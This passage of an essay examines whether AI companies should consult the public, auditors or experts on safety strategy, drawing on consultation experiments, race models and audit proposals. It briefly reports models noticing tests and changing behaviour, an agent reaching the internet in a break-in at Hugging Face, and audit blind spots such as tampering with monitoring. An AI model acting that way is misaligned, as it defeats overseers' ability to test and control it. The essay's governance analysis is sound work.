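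C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares* reports that in September Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued that technical standards let more people outside the laboratories help shape the technology. Whether they do depends on who writes the standards. Amodei's proposal, published a few hours before the November essay, would move more power out of the companies. As Diario TI describes it, a law would let public agencies or licensed third parties test models and block their training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei's plan would give outsiders the power to stop a company, which Pettit's condition requires.

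### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

Companies have also consulted the public directly. According to TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, OpenAI's leaders in 2023 didn't want to decide alone whose values AI should reflect, but were uneasy about leaving the decision only to governments. They had watched social media companies get into political trouble by setting the rules of public debate for billions of people.

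In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each design a democratic process and test it on at least 500 people. Teams could write their own questions or use OpenAI's, such as when, if ever, an assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, and whether an image generator asked for "a CEO" should produce a diverse range of people. OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour because it could change a model to follow the recommendations and compare it with the original. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits. The results would not be binding, at least for now, and OpenAI was more interested in developing better methods than in the specific answers.

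Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied to OpenAI's grant program. Andrew Konya, whose company had helped the United Nations look for common ground in Libya and Yemen, led one of the winning teams. As TIME describes the method, the team consulted a representative sample of the public, and an algorithm picked out the statements that the most demographic groups could agree on. GPT-4 turned these into a policy, experts refined it, and the public commented again and voted. In *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI reports that every guideline this process produced with American participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. These included guidelines on how AI should discuss vaccines.

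Other findings were less encouraging. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Most struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology, and some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. In the Philippines, speech recognition worked badly in participants' own languages, so it was hard to transcribe what they said. In each session, Konya's team found a small group that strongly opposed restricting what an assistant could answer and lost to the majority.

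OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input on model behaviour into its systems. The program changed how the company planned to consult people, but OpenAI's report on the results doesn't identify any rule that the company changed because of participants' answers.

### The constitution that 1,002 Americans wrote

Anthropic used input from the public to train a model. Its training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses those judgments to train the model. Anthropic employees had written the constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

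The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. Huang and colleagues required each person to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

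The researchers then ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The score for a statement $s$ is the product, over the groups $g$, of the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and 99% of its members like a statement, but only 40% of the smaller group do. About 87% of all participants agree, yet the score is only $0.99\times0.40\approx0.40$. That is below the cutoff of 0.723, which the researchers chose to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. A majority therefore couldn't impose a rule that a sizeable minority rejected. The method also left out whatever the two groups disagreed about, including a statement that put the common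 good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. "AI should be an ordained minister" was left out simply because few people agreed with it.

About half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with some of the largest improvements on disability. Both models' answers were more like those of liberals than those of conservatives, even though the public sample was meant to represent the whole country.

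When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### The consultations of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI consulted people about the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. It compared the answers they preferred with what the document required, and changed some passages where the two differed. This was closer to consultation in the strict sense than the grants had been, because OpenAI was asking about a document it used.

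According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic instead drew on outside experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy for *Claude's new constitution* (2026), a much longer account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi objects that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or has to approve them. Zvi would like the company to promise always to consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher there, and the latest Claude model, and to admit publicly if it overrides them, but the proposal doesn't include consulting the public.

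In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* announced dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company has held more than a dozen such meetings, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us*. One topic was whether a model threatened with shutdown is more like a tool about to go silent or a creature facing death. Because the participants are invited, Anthropic learns what people from several moral traditions think, but not what the public wants.

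Anthropic's largest consultation asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. The sample was 80 times the size of the 2023 one, but it included only Claude users, so people who avoid AI because they think it is dangerous had no chance to answer. The report's foreword uses the replies to illustrate AI's benefits.

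None of these consultations asked the public whether to build a more powerful system, how fast to proceed, or what level of danger should stop a training run. The users consulted in 2026 could have raised such questions themselves, but in 2023 the moderators would probably have removed them, as they did other statements that didn't fit a chatbot's constitution. One statement they removed said that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record", a proposal about who should have access to AI, which is closer to strategy than to how a chatbot should behave.

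Companies can find out what the public wants with a fairly small survey. A random sample of 1,002 people measures national opinion to within about 3 percentage points, so OpenAI could have used a survey of that size in August 2026 to learn whether Americans wanted its large training run to restart. OpenAI confined the grants to behaviour because a company can train two versions of a chatbot and compare them but can't try two speeds of AI development on the same world. That is a good reason to begin with behaviour, but the company now says society must decide how far superintelligence should go.

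### Whether the public knows enough

Anthropic's researchers saw this problem in pilots without screening, where people were confused and submitted statements that had nothing to do with AI. If some people struggle to suggest rules for a chatbot, a company might reasonably doubt their views on biological risk thresholds.

Yet the public can help judge how much risk is acceptable without setting the thresholds itself. Suppose a company's experts put the chance that a training run causes a disaster at 1 in 1,000. Outsiders may be unable to improve on that estimate, but knowing how models work isn't enough to decide whether the risk is worth taking for faster medical research, and the experts may have a financial interest in the answer. Critics of Kantrowitz's Science Court made a similar point, that cross-examining experts can't settle how much risk to accept. To make that judgement, the public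 needs honest estimates, including the range of disagreement among experts, so a company must disclose much more to consult on strategy than on behaviour.

Rost adds that people can judge the reasons for a decision only if they can evaluate the system it concerns, which becomes harder as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Recent models can notice when they are being tested and change their behavior. If experts can't tell what a model would do either, they have less of an advantage over the public.

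Unstable public opinion is a harder problem. A company can't stop and restart a training run because poll results changed overnight. OpenAI suggested designing a process thorough enough to reach people's more lasting values and sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to detect real changes. Requiring a large majority would also help, since daily fluctuations would be less likely to reverse the result.

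### Who picks the question and the people

Anthropic was unusually open about the choices it made. It decided to consult Americans, chose the platform and the selection method, and worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to write the 21 sample statements that participants saw first. The Collective Intelligence Project alone handled moderation. The researchers also admitted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so this screen excluded a large part of the population. The screen makes sense for getting usable rules, but less sense if people are entitled to a say because they are exposed to the risk, since someone who has never heard of ChatGPT is just as exposed.

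Publishing the data and the choices, as Anthropic did, lets critics check how the company got its result, for example by rerunning the analysis with a different cutoff. But they can't find out how people would have answered questions left out of the consultation. An independent body could write the questions and recruit the sample, though it would still depend on the company to put the answers into practice. Anthropic doubted that its own team could have trained the models without working closely with the original developers of Constitutional AI.

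### Whether consultation is for show

"Participation washing" means inviting people to take part so that a decision looks more democratic than it is. When OpenAI launched its grants, it listed this as a danger and asked applicants to guard against it. Others still suspected the company of doing it, and VentureBeat ran an article titled *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* TIME doubted that OpenAI would let the public set the rules for its most powerful systems, particularly after the board fired Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. By then, control of advanced AI obviously meant a great deal of money and power. Konya had also been sceptical of OpenAI's intentions at the start of the program.

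The same worry came up at Anthropic's religious dialogues. One participant told Scientific American that everyone was "very interested in listening", but that there was also a question of what to do with the information afterwards.

In the companies' defence, they described the early projects as experiments, and nobody could run a binding global vote with untested methods. The disability principle and the revisions to the Model Spec are also real changes. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, which supporters will count as a success. But if the company doesn't act on what participants tell it, they leave more confident in their influence without having gained any. Critics call this participation washing.

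A company could greatly weaken the charge by announcing beforehand what it will do in response to each possible result. For instance, OpenAI could commit to delaying a training run by three months if most of a properly informed sample opposed it. If a company isn't willing to change its plans whatever the result, "market research" would be a more accurate name for the exercise.

### Whether elected governments should decide instead

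One objection to public consultations is that a thousand people chosen by a survey firm have no authority over anyone else and can't be voted out, while elected governments have that authority and can enforce their decisions. OpenAI described its grants as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it, and Lehane and Amodei both want laws. The objection is largely right on Pettit's version of the argument, because a legislature, unlike a survey, can stop a company.

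OpenAI's former head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, told TIME in 2023 that regulation would not give the largest possible number of people a say. Elections combine hundreds of issues in one vote, and American voters don't represent everyone an American company's model could harm. Governments are also slow. OpenAI made its main decisions about Astra while Congress was still considering its first frontier safety laws.

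Companies also influence legislation. In June, OpenAI (2026) set out which safety laws it supports and said that a comprehensive federal framework, once one exists, should override state laws on the same risks. This is ordinary lobbying, but it means a company that defers to elected governments is also helping to write the rules.

Legislators can decide for themselves and also consult the public. They could require a consultation before a company crosses a dangerous threshold, and have a regulator choose the question and the sample. The company would have to supply the test results, and the regulator would have the power to act on the public's answer.

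## The argument for keeping safety strategy inside the company

If a law forced companies to consult the public, they would have to reveal test results and plans they now keep private. Defenders of keeping strategy internal think some of those disclosures would make AI more dangerous. A candid plan could help other developers build more capable systems, and news of one company's progress could push its rivals to cut corners. Staff might also speak less frankly if outsiders would read what they wrote. Consultation might also be too slow for a field where models change every few months.

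Someone who cares only about safety can hold all of these worries. But companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy and can easily describe a trade secret as a safety risk, so it matters which parts of a safety strategy each worry really covers.

### What a candid plan can give away

A useful safety plan describes the systems a company expects to build and what could go wrong with them. Suppose a company wrote that it was worried about models trained on month-long tasks because early versions had improved much faster than expected. Safety researchers would want to know that, but so would competitors deciding how to spend their computing budgets. Even news of a pause can reveal useful information to competitors. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, rivals learned that the company thought a run of that size was worth paying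 for.

Safety research can also make models more capable. Training on human feedback began largely as alignment research, and companies now use it to make chatbots more useful.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep new research results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Its researchers were trying to understand intelligent systems well enough to align them, and they feared that the same understanding would help other people build those systems sooner. Soares also expected the change to help the researchers think, because some had been avoiding new ideas before they knew whether the ideas were safe to share.

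MIRI's decision to stop publishing its research made it harder for outsiders to check the work or help with it. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research had largely failed, and most outsiders couldn't judge whether more readers would have helped it succeed. Yet MIRI was much more open about its strategy. It publicly explained why it had stopped publishing, and in 2022 its staff challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to make their plans public.

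A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding the company's mistakes, once asked readers of an internet forum what Anthropic should do differently. He promised to read every answer but said he would probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. His caution was reasonable, because if an employee corrected every wrong guess about the company and stayed silent about the right ones, readers would soon work out which were right.

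But critics who get no reply can't improve their criticism. One critic called the design of a published Anthropic experiment an "unforced error". Because the experiment was public, someone who had worked on it could explain that the team had considered the alternatives, and the critic withdrew the word "unforced". Another reader asked Anthropic to clarify what it had promised in its early years about not advancing the state of the art. Anthropic could answer that without revealing anything about how it builds models.

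### Bostrom's verdicts on different kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness is several separate choices, since a developer can publish its governance rules and still keep its code secret. He reached a different conclusion about each.

| What a developer could be open about | Bostrom's verdict | His main reason |
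|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good early on, dangerous once very advanced AI is close | Rivals with the same algorithms end up close together, so the leader can't afford to pause |
| Data | Much like code | Some datasets also contain private information about users |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if it gives away little else | Outsiders can help, and can correct a team's optimism |
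| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may get worse |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust each other feel less pressure to cut corners |

His worry about code depends on the size of the leader's lead. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but one that is a month ahead would lose its lead to any competitor that skipped it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Publishing algorithms shrinks leads because competitors then differ only in computing power and data. It also increases the number of competitors, any of whom might go ahead without safeguards. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda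 and Polborn use a formal model to reach a related result, that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed and less to safety.

Bostrom thought that greater openness about AI research in general could speed up capability work more than safety work, because safety researchers are likely to share their results anyway. But he suggested that outside participation might help safety work more than capability work, because a team that is wrong about its system's capabilities will soon find out, while it can be wrong about safety for a long time. He granted that an exceptionally altruistic team might do better without less conscientious outsiders, but added that most groups will think they are exceptionally altruistic, so the argument is easy to use as a rationalization.

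A company therefore can't use Bostrom's worry about races to justify hiding its goals, its stopping rules or the names of the people who apply them. He concluded that outside contributions to a project's safety work, and outside supervision of its plans and goals, looked desirable. Forecasts and research bets are harder cases for openness, because forecasts reveal capabilities and research bets can reveal the underlying science. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and he was writing when the leading companies still published much of their best research.

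*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) similarly distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. Krakovna also suggests dividing the code itself. A developer would publish the part that defines the system's goal and withhold the part that achieves it, so that people could check the goal without being able to run the system. Today's models don't divide as cleanly into these two parts. The nearest equivalents to the published part are OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, which are already public.

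### A model in which knowing more is dangerous

The mixed verdict on capabilities partly reflects a simple mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four main quantities:

- **Capability**, $x$. Each team gets a random value between 0 and $\mu$. The larger $\mu$ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
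- **Safety**, $s$. Each team chooses a value from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest $x-s$ wins.
- **Disaster risk**, $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a working AI is worth 1 to the winner.
- **Enmity**, $e$, also from 0 to 1. If a rival builds a working AI, the losers get $1-e$.

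Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. Suppose two teams have $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, so that the loser gets nothing even if the rival's AI works. If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses $s=x/2$. With capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, the teams choose safety levels of 0.9 and 0.85. The stronger team wins by 0.9 to 0.85 on capability minus safety, and the risk of disaster is 10%.

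Once each team can see the other's capability, the weaker team will give up almost all its precautions for a chance of winning, because it gets nothing if it loses. That brings its score up to nearly 1.7, so the stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead. The stronger team still wins, but the risk of disaster rises to 90%.

Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the risk. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk. If it knows how far ahead it is, it takes full precautions because it will win anyway, and the risk is zero.

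The overall effect depends on how often the teams turn out to be close. With both capabilities public, the leader's safety level is $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two teams, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over every possible gap gives the expected risk:

$$\int_0^{e}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)\frac{2(\mu-\Delta)}{\mu^2}\,d\Delta$$

The first factor is the risk at a given gap, and the second is how likely that gap is. For $\mu=2$ and $e=1$ the answer is 42%. The same kind of calculation gives the other figures below.

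| What the two teams know | Risk when $\mu=2$, $e=1$ | Risk when $\mu=1$, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the last column, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, secrecy is more dangerous than openness. Ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that doesn't know its own capability gains too little from skimping on safety. But no company can stay ignorant of its own models, so the realistic choice is between the lower two rows.

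Enmity matters at least as much as information. If both capabilities are public and $\mu=2$, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, well below the 33% risk for teams with an enmity of 1 that keep their capabilities secret. So a company that published its plan and made its rivals half as hostile would reduce the danger, even if the plan also revealed how capable its models were. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

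### What later models of races found

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless small leads nearly decide the race. In their main example, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, secrecy becomes safer once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

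Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have made that race less intense. In the case of Sputnik, information made competition more intense. The launch showed Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one case for each combination of secrecy and lead, which isn't enough to test the model.

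*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a long race in which each firm can react to what the other does, and each would stop if it knew the other would. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Those equilibria disappear if the firms see each other's decisions immediately. But when firms trust each other only moderately, news that is faster but still not immediate gives each more reason to wait for the other to stop first, which can ruin an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once.

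In the second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down without stopping for good. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI model gets ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's AI models only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during a delay of length $L$ gains a lead of $L(1-g)$, where $g$ is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If $g$ is one half and AI models stay hidden for six months, the cheater gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before anyone can respond.

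That makes long delays dangerous when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, where restraint lasts only if the delay is short. If disaster is unlikely enough, the firms race no matter how open they are, and if it is likely enough, they can agree to hold back no matter how secretive they are. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting embedded evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. Rivals would need to know only how far a company had got, not its methods.

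The newer results differ from the 2013 one mainly because the newer models let firms respond to each other. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot reward a rival for restraint. The leading AI companies watch each other for years, so the newer models seem closer to their situation. The 2013 model may fit better near the end of a race, when two companies are nearly level and each expects the next AI system to decide the winner. At that point, there is a real case for keeping test scores private.

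In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. More than 300 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. This fits the worry that news of a rival's progress makes people reckless. But the evidence is fairly weak, because these patterns came from exploratory analyses after the planned hypotheses had failed. The competition also worked the same way in every version, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the score would have made anyone act more safely.

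A leader can sometimes slow a race through disclosure. In the model behind *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Secrecy may also be partly a result of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that competition will make developers more secretive and public debate about the risks harder. Kokotajlo dropped the race argument after deciding that the companies were already going about as fast as they could.

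All of these models are about what rivals know of each other's capabilities or progress. They have little bearing on publishing a stopping rule, and none includes the benefit Kokotajlo cares about most, that outsiders might notice the leader's mistakes. The models support some caution about releasing test scores and forecasts, but they are only a weak reason to keep the rest of a safety strategy private.

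### The unilateralist's curse

Information is hard to take back, so one incautious person can make a disclosure for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people know of a finding that would do harm if it got out. They all mean well, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

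$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

Although each person gets it right 90% of the time, the finding still becomes public about two times in three. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should conform to the group in some way. If the ten voted and published only when at least six agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000. In practice, people who work together share information and assumptions, so their errors aren't independent, which weakens the curse but also makes the vote less reliable.

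The same calculation counts against secrecy when any one reviewer can block a disclosure. If a report is safe and useful, and each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record doesn't support a general rule of conformity.

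The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for an employee to ask colleagues before posting a technique that makes models more capable. It matters less for a stopping rule, because publishing one by mistake would mostly cause embarrassment. It is also a poor argument for letting a company decide alone. A company that wrongly judges its model safe to release makes the same mistake as a person who wrongly judges a finding safe to publish, and the chance that someone makes it grows with the number of companies. Consulting well-informed outsiders would reduce that risk, and a company can do so without publishing anything.

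### Whether people think better in private

People write less candidly when they expect outsiders to read the document. A researcher might tell a colleague that there is a one in five chance the company's monitoring would miss a dangerous model, but write that "some uncertainty remains" in a document that journalists, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers will read. The colleague can act on the specific estimate. Redwood Research has a related worry about public safety cases, that the people writing them start looking for reasons why the model is safe. Privacy also lets people suggest bad ideas and change their minds without defending themselves to strangers.

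Central banking provides some evidence. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a delay of about five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after the change in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They found signs that less experienced members conformed more, as the argument from candour predicts. But those members also came better prepared, and this effect seemed to be larger.

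Frank discussion also does little good if it never reaches the people in charge. An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company's leaders missed the warning. Publicity can't explain why they missed it, because the team had no outside audience.

The argument from candour is convincing for conversations, including those about strategy, and for early drafts. Bostrom imagined a laboratory with webcams and microphones always on so that outsiders could follow its management meetings, which hardly anyone wants. A reader who answered the Anthropic researcher's question suggested something close to this, with the company recording everything and publishing it ten years later. Another reader replied that American courts could probably obtain the recordings sooner if someone sued.

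A company can keep its internal safety discussions confidential and still publish what it decided, why, and how much its staff disagreed. The Federal Reserve does roughly this, announcing its decisions at once and releasing transcripts of its meetings years later. An AI company could report, for example, that a third of its safety team thought a model's safeguards were inadequate, without naming them. A company that doesn't want to publish that figure is probably worried about embarrassment.

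### Whether there is time to consult

OpenAI first suspected that Astra was at the Critical level on 7 August 2026, and less than four weeks later it announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. A 60-day public comment period, which is common for US regulations, would have run into October. By then OpenAI might have had a newer model with different weaknesses, while people were still commenting on the old one. If only one company consults, it also falls behind the others, which may be less careful.

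Bostrom also mentions the concern that wide public engagement might produce more conflict than understanding. People who share this concern cite Europe's debates about genetically modified crops, and think that useful technology would have met fewer obstacles if scientists and political elites had dominated the discussion. Supporters of direct democracy reply that programmers and executives have interests of their own. Whichever side is right, a heated debate takes longer, which is a problem for a company in a hurry.

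Speed is a good reason not to consult the public on every model, but the rules change much more slowly than the models. OpenAI published its framework in April 2025 and then had sixteen months before Astra to ask outsiders what the still unwritten "Critical" standard should contain. If it had asked, its staff could have applied the resulting standard in August as quickly as they applied their own.

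Some decisions are also more urgent than others. A company shouldn't have to ask for comments before shutting down a model that is breaking into another company's systems. But the decision to restart training or release a model is usually less urgent and, unlike a shutdown, exposes other people to new risk. A company could keep the power to stop immediately and agree to wait for outside views before it starts again. It would lose some of its lead by waiting, so it is more likely to agree if its rivals have to wait too.

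## The argument for consulting chosen experts in confidence

A company that agrees to wait for outside views still has to decide whom to consult and what to show them. It could show the sensitive material to a few qualified outsiders under agreed terms, and they would then publish their conclusions. Financial audits already work this way. Investors never see most of a firm's records, but they can read the opinion of an auditor who has. Bostrom favoured outside supervision of a project's plans but not the late release of its code, and this arrangement fits both positions well.

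### Why outsiders should check the company's work

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue in detail that third parties should have "deep, secure access to non-public information" so that they can verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. They don't think publication can replace this access. Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, and the public would need experts to interpret much of the rest.

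Supporters of confidential consultation think self-assessment fails partly because members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together, which creates blind spots. The company deciding whether its model is too risky to release is also trying to beat its rivals, so managers may press the safety team to test less or approve the model early. An outside auditor doesn't share the team's assumptions and has no release date to meet. An auditor who works with several companies can also notice when one lacks a safeguard the others rely on.

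The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. Government testers in the United States and Britain found safety problems in models before release, and the companies fixed them but might have found some without the testers. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would probably get more work if companies took the paper's advice.

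### What each level of audit could detect

An auditor who has spent three weeks with one model knows much less than one who has spent three years inside the company, and readers of an audit need to know which kind of auditor did it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels", with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
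|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs |
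| 3. High | Years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of facilities | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

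They recommend the first level as a minimum for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

An audit can assess a company's public model correctly and still miss a riskier one that only its staff use. OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. A first-level audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that took part, might have measured its hacking ability without examining how OpenAI ran its internal tests. Second-level auditors would have had a better chance of spotting the risk, because they would have interviewed staff and read about past incidents, and they might have found the warning that OpenAI's leaders missed.

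Even a perfect audit differs from consultation, because auditors compare a company with a standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet include a safeguards standard for Critical models, so an auditor could not have used it to judge whether such safeguards were adequate. Consulting experts on strategy means asking them whether the company's thresholds, assumptions and pace are sensible, as well as whether it kept its promises.

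### Who pays the auditor

Enron and Wirecard had auditors too. Brundage and colleagues use these scandals to show what can happen when an auditor gets most of its income from a few large clients. Their conditions for independence include the following:

- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- No single client provides too much of an auditor's income. Other fields typically draw the line at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but so few companies build frontier models that AI auditors may need a higher limit.
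- Auditing firms keep audits separate from consulting, and people who move between an auditor and an AI company observe a cooling-off period.
- Payment never depends on the result.

An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still hopes for another contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the company, and they would require such payment at the third level. They also want a separate body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

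The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report. The company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

### What the frameworks promise

Companies have promised much less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

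Companies scored especially low on outside input. Almost every company got 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, the criterion closest to consultation on strategy. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or help design its tests. All twelve got 0% for promising that outside evaluators could report independently and without suppression.

Companies promised more on audits. G42, an Emirati company, committed to a yearly external audit of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were good. In February 2025 xAI committed to having external teams test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment.

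These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it promises, but outsiders can't hold it to a practice it never promised to continue. The scores also seem to cover Anthropic's policy as it stood before version 3, which came out while Stelling and colleagues were still writing.

### Asking for advice and answering it

In its framework, Anthropic promised to solicit input from external experts while developing and conducting its assessments. G42 made a similar promise, but only "as deemed appropriate". Suppose an expert tells a company that its hacking test is too easy. A company that has only promised to solicit input would keep its promise even if it read the advice and did nothing. A company with a duty to answer would have to change the test or explain in writing why it hadn't, before releasing the model. US government agencies must similarly respond to significant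 public comments when they make rules, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't.

OpenAI came close to this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. OpenAI changed the retraining process after hearing their recommendations, recorded which it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

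That is a good model for consultation, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the assessors and asked them how to run a test, not whether to release the model. It had no obligation to answer them and could skip this step next time. OpenAI's standard contract terms, published in the same document, required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. An expert under such a contract might be unable to tell the public that the company had ignored important advice.

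A duty to respond to the experts' advice would be a small burden on a company. It wouldn't have to follow the advice, and it could send sensitive replies only to the experts and its own board.

### Whether rivals count as outsiders

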